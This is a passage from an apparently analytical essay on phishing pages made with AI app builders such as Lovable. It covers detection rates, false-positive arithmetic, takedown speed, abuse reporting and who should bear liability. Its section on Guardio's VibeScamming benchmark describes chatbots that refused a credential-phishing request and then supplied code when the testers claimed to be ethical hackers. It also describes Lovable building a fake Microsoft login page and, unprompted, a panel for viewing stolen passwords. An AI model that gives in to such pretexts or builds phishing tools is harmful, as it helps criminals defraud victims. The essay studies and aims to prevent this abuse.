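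Ji and colleagues found that AI-written login forms tend to specify spacing and borders but not fonts. A mail filter might use this pattern to identify AI-made pages, but it wouldn't help Lovable tell malicious pages from legitimate ones, because AI wrote both.

### Pages before and after publication

A scanner can open the finished page in a browser to see what a visitor would see. Many detectors then look for a famous logo at an address that doesn't belong to the logo's owner. One such detector, Phishpedia, caught 53.1% of the phishing kits in Ji and colleagues' tests but only 15.5% of the AI-written pages, largely because few of those pages reproduced the logo. However, 84.4% of them included the brand's name, so the researchers recommend looking for a brand name together with a login or payment form.

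Some of the usual signs of a malicious site are missing when apps share a domain. For example, the age of lovable.app doesn't show how recently someone made a page on it. *PhiShark2026* (2026), a dataset for phishing research, compares domain registration and server data only for sites outside free hosting, because on a free subdomain those data often describe the host rather than the customer.

Redirect pages are even harder to catch because a scanner has to follow their links to find anything wrong, and a link that is harmless before publication may lead to a malicious site an hour later. Unit 42 found two AI-made landing pages in May 2025 that only linked to credential-stealing sites elsewhere. Netcraft describes cryptocurrency scams that start with a polished AI-made site and take the victim through several more steps before the theft.

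Live scanning can catch such changes, but a daily scan like Lovable's may leave a page up for most of a day before checking it. Scanners also have to deal with cloaking, which hides malicious content from them. *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) cites an earlier study in which 96.5% of 2,933 phishing kits contained cloaking, most often a check of the visitor's browser or IP address.

Their own system uses a language model to choose a location, network and browser settings that make the scanner resemble the intended victim. In a 21-day trial, it improved phishing detection by up to 33.8% over a standard scanner, but took almost 17 seconds per address. At that speed, checking a million live apps every day would take nearly 200 copies of the system running around the clock. A platform would probably reserve it for apps that already looked suspicious.

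An app builder has less need to disguise its scanner when checking pages it hosts, because it holds the code for both the harmless version and the harmful one. It loses that advantage when a page links to another site. The arithmetic puzzle hosted on Lovable led to a fake Microsoft login on another company's server, where Lovable could see only what any other visitor could.

### Guardio's benchmark

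The best-known test of an AI builder's safeguards is Guardio Labs' *VibeScamming* (April 2025). Researchers at Guardio, which sells browser protection, posed as a beginner who wanted to steal Microsoft passwords by text message. They used free accounts to send the same scripted requests to ChatGPT, Claude and Lovable.

The opening request described the scheme without calling it a scam. ChatGPT and Claude refused, then supplied code when the researchers claimed to be ethical hackers. Lovable immediately made a convincing fake Microsoft login page and put it online at an address containing "login-microsft-com". It declined to help send the messages or store the passwords.

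The researchers then asked for improvements in five areas: copying the real page's appearance, avoiding detection, hosting, collecting passwords and writing the messages. Lovable provided the storage it had refused earlier and added an unrequested control panel for viewing stolen passwords. The early refusal achieved very little because Lovable didn't apply it to later requests in the same scheme.

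Guardio Labs gave each AI tool up to 380 points for how useful it was to a scammer, then converted the totals to a scale on which 10 meant very resistant to abuse. ChatGPT scored 8.0, Claude 4.3 and Lovable 1.8.

The scores partly reflect what each product is for. Lovable received 19 of the 20 abuse points for hosting, compared with 11 for Claude and 4 for ChatGPT, mainly because Lovable hosts pages, while the chatbots could only recommend places to host them. A builder with excellent safeguards might still score poorly on hosting. The test also covered only one brand and one kind of scam, and Guardio Labs judged the quality of the results itself.

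Guardio had a commercial reason to publish alarming results, and the article ends by recommending its product. But Proofpoint got much the same result in its own tests of Lovable, so the basic finding doesn't depend on Guardio's tests alone.

### What Lovable changed

The benchmark describes Lovable before it began scanning for abuse in July 2025. The following month, Lovable's head of security wrote in *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security* (Andriushchenko, 2025) that the company checked every piece of content against more than a dozen of its own policies and blocked about 1,000 projects a day. Staff had also taken down over 300 sites in two weeks.

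These figures show that Lovable was enforcing its rules, but not how much of the abuse it caught. Staff removed an average of about 21 sites a day. If the automated checks missed only those, they would have caught about 98% of abusive projects, but staff can remove only sites that someone has found. The 1,000 blocked projects also cover every kind of banned content, and one persistent criminal might account for several of them.

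Later in 2025, Lovable partnered with Guardio, which had given it 1.8 out of 10. Guardio now scans every new Lovable site for phishing, scams and "bridge pages", which conceal the harmful site behind them. The announcement includes a claim that the partnership has prevented millions of harmful visits, but no explanation of how they were counted.

The two companies also leave the timing of the scan unclear. CTech's *Vibe coding unicorn Lovable and Israel's Guardio partner to tackle AI-generated web* reports that the system blocks sites before they go live, but Andriushchenko is quoted there as saying it scans each site "as it's published". If sites can go live before the scan finishes, some victims could visit a malicious site before it is blocked.

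Some phishing still got through. In May 2026, Axios reported on the brand clones that Red Access had found on Lovable, including the fake Bank of America site. Pages imitating such famous brands should be among the easiest for a scanner to catch. But without a count, we can't tell from these examples whether Lovable misses one phishing page in a hundred or half of them.

Other reports of continuing abuse are weaker evidence. SC Media's *Illicit activity powered by Lovable website builder abuse on the rise* says criminals were still making malicious sites despite the new protections, but it relies on campaigns reported by Proofpoint, most of which predate those protections. Particle.news' *AI Site Builder Lovable Still Fuels Phishing and Malware Despite New Safeguards* mentions independent tests in which Lovable still made fraudulent sites. Nobody appears to have published a full repeat of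 Guardio's benchmark since the changes, and Guardio is no longer the right company to run one.

### How many honest projects for each bad one?

Academic tests give error rates that Lovable and Guardio don't. Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, tested several detectors on 19,131 phishing sites and 243 honest ones. GPT 4.1 caught 93.9% of the phishing sites and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the honest ones, often because those sites asked for personal data. It classed another 22.2% of the honest sites as uncertain.

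PhishIntention, an older kind of detector that relies on a list of known brands, wrongly flagged 0.4% of the honest sites but caught only 27.9% of the phishing sites. It had scored 96% in the FreePhish study, so these results depend heavily on which pages the researchers choose.

Because nearly all the projects on a builder are honest, even a 2.9% false positive rate can flag more honest projects than abusive ones. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that people start roughly one million Lovable projects a week, or about 143,000 a day. Suppose that 0.2% of them are abusive, the same invented share as in the sign-up example. There would then be 286 abusive projects a day and about 142,600 honest ones. A scanner with GPT 4.1's error rates would catch 268 of the abusive projects and wrongly flag about 4,100 honest ones, or about 15 for each abusive project caught.

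The general formula is:

honest projects flagged per abusive project caught = f(1 − p) / (d × p)

Here p is the share of projects that are abusive, d is the share of abusive projects the scanner catches, and f is the share of honest projects it wrongly flags. Nobody outside Lovable knows p, so the table covers 0.05% to 5%, the range of phishing shares that *PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025) uses to make its tests of detectors more realistic.

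| Scanner | 0.05% abusive | 0.2% abusive | 1% abusive | 5% abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 (catches 93.9%, wrongly flags 2.9%) | 61 | 15 | 3 | 0.6 |
| GPT 4.1, if "uncertain" also counts as a flag (99%, 25%) | 507 | 126 | 25 | 4.8 |
| PhishIntention (27.9%, 0.4%) | 29 | 7.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| An invented better scanner (90%, 0.1%) | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The same scanner can look excellent or far too aggressive depending on how common abuse is. If a platform drives criminals away, its scanner will flag more honest projects for each malicious one it catches, even though the scanner hasn't changed.

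The number of new projects affects the workload but not the ratio. The research firm Sacra says users had created more than 70 million Lovable projects by September 2026, up from the 50 million that The Next Web reported in June. That suggests closer to 200,000 new projects a day, and proportionally more mistakes.

The false positive rates are uncertain because GPT 4.1 flagged only seven honest sites and PhishIntention only one. GPT 4.1's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%, and PhishIntention's from almost zero to about 2%. To show with reasonable confidence that a scanner wrongly flags fewer than one honest project in a thousand, a tester would need to scan about 3,000 honest apps without a false positive. The honest sites in Ji and Kim's test also belonged to well-known brands, not to hobbyists with free subdomains. Models newer than GPT 4.1 may well make fewer errors.

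Lovable probably flags a smaller share of honest projects than GPT 4.1 did. *Lovable surges toward 8 million users after $200 million funding round* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that users were starting 100,000 projects a day in November 2025. The 1,000 projects that Lovable blocked each day in August equal 1% of that number. So even if every blocked project had been honest, the false positive rate would have been about 1%, or 2% if Lovable had only half as many new projects in August.

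A platform could have staff review flagged projects before blocking them, but that gets expensive. In the 0.2% example, GPT 4.1 would flag almost 4,400 projects a day. If each review took five minutes, the platform would need about 45 full-time reviewers, and honest users whose projects were flagged would have to wait for the result.

The platform could use fewer resources by first narrowing the group of projects it scans. Suppose it closely checks only projects that name a well-known brand and also ask for a password or card number, and that 60% of abusive projects but only 2% of honest ones do both. These shares are invented too. The group would contain about 170 abusive projects and 2,850 honest ones. GPT 4.1 would catch 161 of the abusive projects and, at its usual error rate, wrongly flag 82 honest ones.

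That error rate is too optimistic for this group, because its honest projects are the ones that look most like phishing. If GPT 4.1 wrongly flagged 20% of them, it would stop 570 honest projects, or 3.5 for each abusive one caught. That ratio is still far below 15, but the closer check would miss the 40% of abusive projects outside the group, including most redirect pages. The platform would need another way to find those, such as following links from new accounts.

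### Copies with an honest purpose

Some honest projects look almost identical to phishing. A company might rebuild its own login page on Lovable, with its real name and logo and a working password form. Detectors often flag a page as phishing when a brand appears at an address the brand's owner doesn't control, and a company's test page at a lovable.app address fits that description.

Lovable's rule treats one-to-one copies as malicious and has no exception for the owner, so it would technically cover this page too if the company is well known. A sensible reviewer would make an exception. The company could prove its identity by adding a code to its domain settings, which a phisher couldn't do without control of the domain. A freelance designer working for the company would need its help, but the check would take minutes.

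Security training is a harder case, because companies do send employees fake login pages to see who falls for them. Lovable's phishing rule allows educational content but bans fake login pages that mislead people into giving up sensitive information. A labelled screenshot in a course should be fine, but a realistic test page probably isn't. The platform shouldn't allow a page just because the user says it's for training, since the "ethical hacker" story worked on ChatGPT and Claude in Guardio's test. It could let companies that have proved their identity build test pages that don't save passwords. It could also leave such tests to specialist training firms, with little effect on most users.

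Parody needs more leeway. Campaigners might copy an oil company's home page and rewrite the text to attack its record on pollution. Lovable's impersonation rules allow criticism and clearly labeled fiction and art, but the rule on one-to-one copies doesn't repeat those exceptions. A page with rewritten text arguably isn't a one-to-one copy, but a scanner that compares logos and layout could easily flag it, and the oil company would have a strong incentive to report it as phishing.

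A student's copy of a streaming service's home page may be one-to-one. Lovable's rule covers publishing and sharing, so the student can probably practise on a private draft. Handing it in to a teacher through a public link would break the rule unless the student changed the name and logo. Changing them is a fairly small sacrifice for a student and removes most of the danger to anyone who comes across the page.

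The rule catches only close copies, and the AI-written phishing pages in Ji and colleagues' study were not very close on average. Lovable has to rely on its broader rules against phishing and impersonation for the rest. For harmless copies, a visible label and disabled forms would protect visitors about as well as removal, though a platform would still have to check for links to a phishing page.

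Wrongly blocking an app can do serious damage even if the owner later wins an appeal. In an Apple developer forum thread, *Possible increase in false positive “Fraudulent Website Warning” detections in Safari* (2026), one developer described moving a product to a new domain in July after Safari labelled the old one fraudulent. Safari flagged the new domain within hours, apparently because the old address redirected to it. Google's tools found nothing wrong with either domain. This is one person's account of a browser warning, but an app-building platform's scanner could also wrongly flag an honest shop.

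### Private drafts

Scanning requests and code means inspecting projects their owners haven't published. Andriushchenko's phrase "every piece of content", taken literally, includes these drafts. Under EU law, ordinary hosts can't be given a general duty to monitor what they store, so Lovable mostly decides for itself how closely to inspect drafts.

Some projects contain very sensitive material. Red Access found exposed apps on several platforms, including one that, according to Axios, had summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. KIberblick describes a leaking forum on Lovable with more than 80,000 profiles and 200,000 chat messages. People who build apps like these may be just as careless about what they put in a draft.

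A phishing scan rarely needs such records because it can usually check the request, the code and the page without opening the database. The AI already has to process the request, so an automatic check at that moment exposes little additional data. Keeping flagged drafts for months, letting staff browse them, or sending them to an outside company such as Guardio creates bigger risks.

Stored projects can also leak. Borecraft (2026) describes a flaw, disclosed in April, that let a researcher with a free Lovable account obtain database credentials and personal data from another user's app. Borecraft also repeats a claim, which it had not reproduced, that the flaw affected older projects across the platform. Either way, a flaw like this could expose more data if a platform keeps extra copies of drafts for scanning.

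A draft that only its owner can open can't steal anyone else's password, so a platform could limit itself to light automatic checks until other people can see the page. They may be able to see it before the user clicks "publish". In Guardio's test, the fake Microsoft login page already had a working web address when it was only a preview. If strangers can open a preview link, the platform should scan the page as if it were published.

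## How quickly must abusive apps come down, and who checks the mistakes?

Some phishing pages will get past any sign-up check or scanner, and the platform then has to take them down. Most victims visit a phishing page within hours of its launch, so even a removal that seems prompt can come too late for most of them. But staff who rush also take down legitimate apps, and the owners need a way to get their apps restored.

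### How long phishing pages last

Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, followed reported phishing sites for eight weeks and checked twice an hour whether each was still online. Excluding the sites of one large gang, the average lifetime was 62 hours, but half the sites were gone within 20 hours. A few long-lived sites raised the average, including one that lasted more than seventeen weeks.

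Some free hosts removed phishing sites much faster than others. Half of the phishing sites on Yahoo's free hosting were gone within about 7 hours, compared with 38 hours on the Russian host by.ru. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because most of the by.ru sites impersonated eBay, which may have been slow to complain. An Italian host, alice.it, removed nothing for roughly the first month that phishers used it, then became much quicker. A new app-building platform could easily have the same delay if it opens free publishing to everyone before it has anyone reading complaints.

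*The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) compared phishing with other kinds of illegal site and concluded that the motivation of whoever wanted a site removed mattered more than the law or the criminals' technical tricks.

| Kind of site | Who was seeking removal | Average lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing on free hosts, known to the impersonated company | The company | 4 hours |
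| Phishing on free hosts, unknown to the company | Probably nobody | 115 hours |
| Fake escrow agents | Volunteers | 222 hours |
| Sites recruiting people to launder money | Volunteers, as a low priority | 308 hours |
| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police, country by country | 719 hours |
| Illegal online pharmacies | Apparently nobody | 1,371 hours |

The two phishing rows cover only two brands, both owned by one company, and the sites the company missed may have been harder to find for other reasons. The pharmacies ran on a network of hijacked machines, which made them hard to remove. But phishing sites on such networks lasted only 96 hours on average, so the hosting can't explain most of the difference.

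Bank of America looks for fake pages in its name on platforms such as Lovable, but a fake shop with an invented name has only its customers to report it, and they may wait weeks for a parcel before they complain. A platform that relies on reports will therefore probably leave the shop up much longer than the fake bank page.

More recently, *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tracked 286,237 phishing addresses over five months. Half the pages were gone within 5.5 hours of detection, but the mean was 54 hours. The median was under two hours for pages impersonating the US Postal Service and almost nine for those impersonating Facebook. Hosts may have become faster since 2007, but the two studies used different sources of reports, and phishers sometimes abandon pages themselves.

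*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) reports a much longer average of 11.5 days from detection until the phishing domain is cancelled. But a domain can stay registered after the phishing page on it is gone, and a page on a free subdomain can be removed without cancelling any domain, so this figure is little help in estimating how quickly app builders remove abusive apps.

### When the victims arrive

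How long a phishing page stays up matters only if people are still visiting it. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured these visits in *Sunrise to Sunset* with help from a large payments company. Many phishing pages load logos and other files from the real company's servers, so the company could see when its customers opened a fake page. The researchers studied 404,628 phishing addresses over a year.

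The average phishing campaign took 21 hours from the first victim to the last. Anti-phishing organisations detected it about nine hours after the first visit, by which time 63% of the victims had visited. Fewer than 1% of the addresses were on free hosts' subdomains, so the timing on an app builder could differ.

Trusteer, a security company, published an even steeper curve in 2010. According to iTnews' *First hour of a phishing campaign the most effective*, half of the victims respond within an hour, 80% within five hours and 90% within ten. KnowBe4, a security-training company, gives the end of the same curve as about 29 hours. If victims arrive steadily between those points and each loses the same amount, the value of a takedown falls very quickly:

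| Page removed after | Victims who have already responded | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 6 hours | 82% | 18% |
| 24 hours | 97% | 3% |
| 48 hours | 100% | None |

Trusteer's technology chief argued that blocking a site after five to ten hours was almost pointless. Trusteer sold browser protection, so it had an interest in making takedowns look too slow. Its curve shows about 88% of victims responding within nine hours, compared with the 63% that Oest and colleagues measured.

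Other evidence suggests that late removal still helps. Moore and Clayton estimated in 2007 that a typical phishing site had about 18 victims if it came down within a day, and eight more for each further day. At that rate, removing a site after 24 hours instead of a week would prevent 48 of 66 victims (73%), though they had usable daily figures for only twenty sites. Phishers can also keep a site in use for weeks by sending new emails. Later research quoted by Threatpost found that they were still sending spam for about 60% of the sites that survived a month.

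A deadline that starts with a report also doesn't protect anyone who visited before the report. If a report reaches the platform nine hours after the first victim, Trusteer's curve implies that removing the page at once would spare 12% of the victims, removing it an hour later would spare 10%, and removing it a day later would spare nobody. On Oest and colleagues' figures, immediate removal could spare about 37%. The 48 hours that American law allows for removing intimate images would be far too long for phishing. Even an instant response to such a report would come too late for most victims, so platforms have a strong reason to look for phishing themselves.

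A platform with a long queue should deal first with the pages people are visiting. The largest tenth of the attacks in Oest and colleagues' data accounted for 89% of the victims, and a host can see its own traffic. It also helps to know whether the phishing emails link to the page directly or through a redirect. Only 4% of the emails that the researchers matched to a page linked to it directly. Removing a Lovable page that serves as the redirect breaks the link in every email already sent. If the Lovable page is the final page, the criminal may be able to point the redirect at a replacement within minutes.

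Victims' money may still be in their accounts when a phishing page comes down. In the same study, fraudulent transactions happened an average of five days after the victim's visit. A phishing page that stores passwords in Lovable's built-in database leaves a list of people whose accounts could still be secured. Deleting the project would destroy that list, so the platform should first preserve it and warn the impersonated company.

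Fast removal seems to do little to drive phishers away. Nosyk and colleagues found almost no relationship between how long phishing domains stayed up at a registrar and how many phishers used it. A phishing page can apparently earn enough in a few hours to pay for the next one.

### What makes a report usable

A report needs the page's exact address, including anything after the domain name, because the harmful page may be several clicks inside an ordinary-looking app. It also needs evidence, such as a screenshot and the name of the company being impersonated. Evidence matters more when the page is cloaked, because staff who open the link may see a harmless version. The reporter should therefore say when they saw the page and on what device, and leave contact details in case staff can't find the harmful version.

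In May 2026, the security firm Red Access argued with several platforms over a report that lacked these details. The firm had found thousands of apps exposing sensitive data, along with the phishing sites described earlier. A Lovable spokesperson told Axios that the report it received didn't "include any URLs or technical specifics that would allow us to verify" the findings. Base44, another AI builder, said Red Access had "deliberately withheld the URLs". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, complained that the firm gave only 24 hours' notice before going to the press.

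If the platforms' account is right, they had good reason to do nothing about apps they couldn't identify. That excuse is weaker for the phishing sites, because Lovable could search its own projects for the names of Bank of America and FedEx, and it did begin removing such sites. Red Access may have worried about circulating a list of leaking databases, which would be valuable to thieves, but that is no reason to keep a fake bank site's address from the company hosting it.

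Experiments suggest that detailed abuse reports work better. In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore sent reports in autumn 2011 about websites that were spreading malware and found that detailed notices worked immediately. In a later randomised experiment on hacked websites, detailed reports again increased the clean-up rate. It made no measurable difference whether they came from an individual, a university or an established anti-malware organisation, which is encouraging for ordinary people who report abuse. However, the owner of a hacked website usually wants it fixed, whereas the owner of an abusive page on an app builder is the criminal, so removal depends on the platform's staff.

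Reporting abuse doesn't always speed up takedowns, and it helps most when it gives the company new information. Nosyk and colleagues reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars, and those domains stayed up for an average of 70 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for domains they didn't report. They think the registrars may already have known about most of the domains from other sources.

Organisations ignore many of the reports they receive. In *From Victims to Defenders*, Sun, Kokulu and colleagues (2024) built harmless imitation phishing sites and reported them as if they were real. Nobody opened or scanned 28.5% of the sites, and only 13.9% were blocked. These reports mostly tested the impersonated companies rather than the hosts. In a separate experiment with 89 people, the main thing that discouraged people from reporting phishing to companies was poor feedback or no clear outcome.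 A platform could send a short message saying "we removed it" with almost no effort.

### Reporting a page to Lovable, Replit or Vercel

Lovable takes phishing reports by email and asks for the site's address, a description and evidence. Brand owners must also send their official website and proof that they own the brand. Lovable gives active phishing priority, but it isn't clear whether its promised 24 hours start when the report arrives or when staff confirm the violation. Netcraft's *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?* gives 24 hours as the industry average and less than one hour for the fastest programmes.

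Lovable has separate forms for reporting abuse, appealing a project's removal and appealing an account's closure. It doesn't review reports that are incomplete or sent to the wrong inbox. That saves staff time, but a victim who has just lost money may not know which form to use. If a report contains a working web address and the words "fake bank", someone should review it even if the rest is blank.

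Replit offers a report button and an email address for phishing, and invites security organisations to arrange automated reporting. Its reporting page gives no deadline. The button is next to projects and profiles on Replit's own site, so someone who followed a link from an email probably won't see it. Vercel has worked with Okta on ways to report phishing pages, according to Bordjiba and De la Hoz. Netlify didn't answer Axios's questions about the Red Access findings.

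Lovable's and Replit's help pages don't give a median removal time, the share of takedowns that are mistaken, or the success rate of appeals, and neither does Okta's account of Vercel. A customer choosing between Lovable and Replit can't tell from those pages which is more likely to take down a legitimate shop, or how long the shop would be offline.

### Mistaken and malicious reports

The best evidence on bad takedown notices comes from copyright law. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample from more than 108 million requests, nearly all of which asked Google to remove search results. Almost 30% of the sampled requests were questionable, and about one in 25 named material that plainly didn't match the copyrighted work.

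Those percentages don't apply directly to phishing. A host can see that a page has a bank's logo and sends passwords to Telegram, but it usually can't tell whether a customer has a licence for a photograph or a good fair-use defence. Copyright owners also send notices in huge automated batches, and these were the main source of the errors in the Google sample.

Phishing reports may be worse than copyright notices in other ways. The registrar figures given earlier suggest that most reports sent through open forms don't lead to confirmed phishing. Namecheap and its sister company confirmed only 27%, though some of the unconfirmed reports may have described real phishing that was already gone or hidden by cloaking. American copyright law also requires the sender of a notice to make a declaration under penalty of perjury, and it lets the customer demand the material back. A phishing report usually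 has neither safeguard.

Hosts have acted on false notices. Moore and Clayton describe a 2003 test in which Oxford researchers posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, published in the nineteenth century, and then falsely claimed that it was still in copyright. A British provider removed it. An American provider insisted on a legal declaration, which the researchers weren't willing to make, and left the text online. In a similar Dutch test the following year, seven of ten providers removed an out-of-copyright text, taking between three hours and three days.

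People also send false notices on purpose. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* describes a false copyright claim that briefly took down an article criticizing a search-marketing firm. A dog groomer could similarly report a rival's booking page as phishing, and a hurried reviewer might believe the report because the page does ask for names and phone numbers. A mistake can do much more damage on a shared domain, as when itch.io's registrar took the whole site offline over one page.

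The damage from a mistaken takedown depends on what the platform switches off. Removing one page affects one project, but closing a freelancer's account could take down thirty clients' websites. If the platform also deletes the database, a successful appeal won't restore the bookings stored there. It therefore makes sense that Lovable has separate appeal forms for projects and accounts. A reviewer who finds one project suspicious should ideally judge the account's other projects separately, unless the account is new or the projects are obviously related.

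The number of appeals is a poor measure of mistaken takedowns. Urban and colleagues found that customers rarely contest copyright takedowns, and nobody protested in the British and Dutch tests either, because the researchers had posted the texts themselves. Beginners on a free plan may assume the platform is right, or rebuild the app elsewhere. A platform would learn more by having a second reviewer check a random sample of takedowns each month without seeing the first reviewer's decision. Appeals should also go to someone other than the person who removed the app.

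### Remove, suspend or warn

Deletion is the only response a platform can't reverse. A temporary suspension protects visitors just as well, provided the platform blocks the page and anything that collects data from it. Staff can keep the code and data while they check the report, then restore a legitimate app within minutes.

A rough calculation suggests when platforms should suspend reported pages before checking them. Suppose that 27 of every 100 reports are correct, as at Namecheap, and that each real phishing page has 18 victims in its first day, or 0.75 an hour. Suspending all 100 pages for an hour would spare about 20 victims and take 73 honest projects offline. At the estimated loss of $572 per victim that Moore and Clayton used, this would prevent about $11,600 in losses, or $159 for each honest project taken offline.

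Very few free projects lose $159 from an hour offline, though a busy shop could. The numbers are old, and reports to a registrar differ from reports to an app builder, so the exact figure doesn't matter much. The estimate still supports suspending new free projects quickly, but having a person spend a few minutes reviewing an established shop before suspending it.

If a platform automatically suspended every reported page, a malicious competitor could close a rival's shop for an hour by filing a false report. The platform could require a second sign of abuse before suspending a page, such as a scanner's warning or a form asking for card details on a new account. It could also act immediately on reports from people whose earlier reports were nearly always right, and stop doing so if their accuracy fell.

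A warning page like ngrok's is less drastic than a takedown, and might suit a suspicious page that doesn't ask for passwords or other secrets. It is a bad choice for a confirmed fake login page, because people who believe the phishing email that sent them there are the most likely to click past the warning.

Some organisations replace a removed phishing page with a lesson about phishing. *Emerging Phishing Trends and Effectiveness of the Anti-Phishing Landing Page* (2014) reports that 46% of users who appeared in the data in both January and April 2014 had fewer hits in April, and treats this as evidence that the lesson worked. But even if the lesson had no effect, one would expect roughly half of these users to have fewer hits by chance. A replacement page could still give practical help by telling visitors to call their bank if they have entered a card number.

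### Repeat offenders and shared warnings

Many platforms use a strike system, in which the first violation brings a warning and later ones bring a suspension and then closure of the account. That suits a student who copied a famous home page without knowing the rule. But a phisher can use a second chance to defraud more people, so one confirmed case of phishing should be enough to close the account. The account holder should be able to appeal, in case the page was a security test or someone had hijacked the account.

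The same page may then come back under a new account. Moore and Clayton observed in 2008 that phishing sites often returned because free hosts didn't check whether a supposedly different person was uploading identical content. Now that AI can rewrite the code, it is more useful to look for details that are inconvenient to change than for identical content. These include the Telegram channel receiving the stolen cards, the cryptocurrency wallet or the server that collects the passwords. Lovable could search its existing projects for the same details and block new projects that contain them.

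Other platforms could also use these details, which security people call indicators. If Lovable removes a fake UPS page and tells Replit and Vercel where the page sent card numbers, they can look for other pages that send data to the same place. If a page leads to a fake Microsoft login hosted elsewhere, Lovable should also tell the login's host, since removing the first page leaves the login running.

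Keeping such information private can be costly. Takedown companies that worked for banks used to withhold their lists of phishing sites from one another for competitive reasons. CircleID (2008) reports that Moore and Clayton found a site lasted about five days longer when the responsible company didn't know about it, and two days longer when the company learned of it later than someone else. They roughly estimated the harm from longer-lived sites at $330 million a year, according to Threatpost.

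App builders compete too, but they have less reason to keep indicators secret because they don't sell takedowns. They can share a wallet address or a collection server without revealing a customer's name or private drafts. The main danger is that one platform's mistake spreads to the others. If Lovable wrongly lists the messaging channel an honest dog groomer uses for bookings, Replit and Vercel might block the groomer as well, and an appeal to Lovable alone wouldn't lift those blocks. Each shared indicator therefore needs a named source, an expiry date and a way for that source to withdraw it from every platform.

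## Who should bear the duty: the builder, the model provider or someone else?

Several companies have some control over a phishing page, and the law could make any of them responsible for stopping it. The app builder is the obvious choice when it also hosts the page. The case is weaker when a customer moves the code to another company's server, because the builder can no longer take the page down.

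### Gatekeepers

Lawyers and accountants can be liable for a client's fraud, even though the client planned it and kept the money. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when rules like this make sense and defined gatekeepers as people who can disrupt a wrong by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer.

*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) sets out Kraakman's four conditions for gatekeeping and applies his theory to the internet. Ordinary penalties must fail to deter serious misconduct, and gatekeepers must lack enough reason of their own to step in. Gatekeepers must also be able to prevent the misconduct reliably, even if wrongdoers can turn to other suppliers, and the law must be able to get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

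App builders clearly meet the first condition, since a phisher may leave behind only a throwaway email address. Whether they meet the second is less certain. Lovable scans for abuse voluntarily, but it started only after Guardio published embarrassing test results. In the FreePhish study, some free website builders removed most of the phishing pages reported to them, while others removed hardly any. Private incentives therefore seem to work at only some companies.

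The third condition is the hardest to meet, because a phisher whom Lovable turns away can go to another host. Whether the fourth is met depends on the duty. Acting on a report with a screenshot takes a few minutes, whereas a scanner strict enough to catch redirect pages could flag thousands of legitimate projects. Kraakman's theory therefore supports a duty to act on good reports much more strongly than a duty to catch all abuse.

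Kraakman also described different roles for gatekeepers. Bouncers turn away people who fail a simple test, chaperones monitor a client over a long relationship, and whistleblowers alert the authorities. Lovable would be a bouncer at sign-up and something like a chaperone while a customer builds an app. Zittrain thought bulletin-board operators would struggle as chaperones because they would have to understand everything people posted. Lovable has an advantage over them because its AI has to process every request anyway. But its users start about a million projects a week, so it would struggle to know them as well as an accountant knows a few clients.

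### Lichtman and Posner's argument

Lichtman and Posner (2004) argued in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* that internet providers should bear some responsibility for viruses and worms that their subscribers spread. In one of their examples, a delivery driver injures someone. If the driver is easy to identify and can pay, it hardly matters whether the law also holds the employer liable, because the two can divide the cost in the employment contract. But if the driver has no money, an employer who isn't liable has too little reason to inspect the van.

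Indirect liability is worth considering when the wrongdoer is out of the law's reach or when the parties can't settle responsibility by contract. Both are true of phishing on Lovable, because the phisher is hard to find and a victim can't negotiate with Lovable before opening a link.

Lichtman and Posner also consider control (the ability to detect or deter the wrong) and "activity level" (how much of a risky activity a company chooses to do). Even a careful delivery firm causes some accidents, and having to pay for them makes it consider their cost when deciding how many deliveries to make. Similarly, liability could make Lovable consider the harm from phishing when deciding how much free publishing to offer.

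Neither factor is enough by itself. A telephone company could reduce prank calls by monitoring its customers more closely, but Lichtman and Posner think the loss of privacy and the interference with ordinary calls would probably make liability a bad idea. A published page is much less private than a phone call, but an unpublished draft is closer to a call, so the argument for making Lovable inspect drafts is weaker than the argument for making it inspect published pages.

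They also reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse. Some taxi businesses put each cab in a separate company to limit what an injured person can recover. An app builder could do something similar by moving its hosting to a subsidiary or deleting customers' requests as soon as the AI has answered them. But deleting requests also protects honest customers' privacy, so a court would have to ask why the builder deleted them.

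This argument resembles the economic principle that responsibility should usually fall on the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) uses the principle to argue that online platforms should have a duty of care. Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, accepts the principle but warns that the least-cost avoider is difficult to identify. For phishing, the least-cost avoider can change at each step.

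### Comparing the companies

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, published in July 2026, observes that nobody in an AI supply chain has complete information about the system. A free Lovable page is a partial exception because Lovable has the account, the code and the live page. But Lovable may never see the email that brings victims to the page, or a fake login on another site.

| Party | What it may not know | Who suffers if it blocks by mistake | A duty that might suit it |
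|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Whether anyone publishes the page | One user, or all of a builder's users if it cuts the builder off | Refuse plainly abusive requests |
| Builder that also hosts | What happens in emails and on linked sites | One customer and the app's visitors | Look for abuse, remove it and search for copies |
| Separate host | What the customer asked the AI for | One customer and the site's visitors | Remove pages after a credible report |
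| Database supplier | What the page looks like | Everyone who uses the app | Secure stolen records after a report |
| Registrar | What the page's code does | Everyone who uses the domain, including for email | Suspend domains used only for abuse |
| Payment firm | Thefts that don't involve a payment | A seller waiting for money | Check sellers and hold suspicious payments |
| Browser | Who made the page | A site's visitors, wherever its host is | Warn visitors and correct mistakes quickly |
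| Impersonated brand | Pages that nobody has reported to it | An honest site owner, if a host believes its report | Report fakes with evidence |

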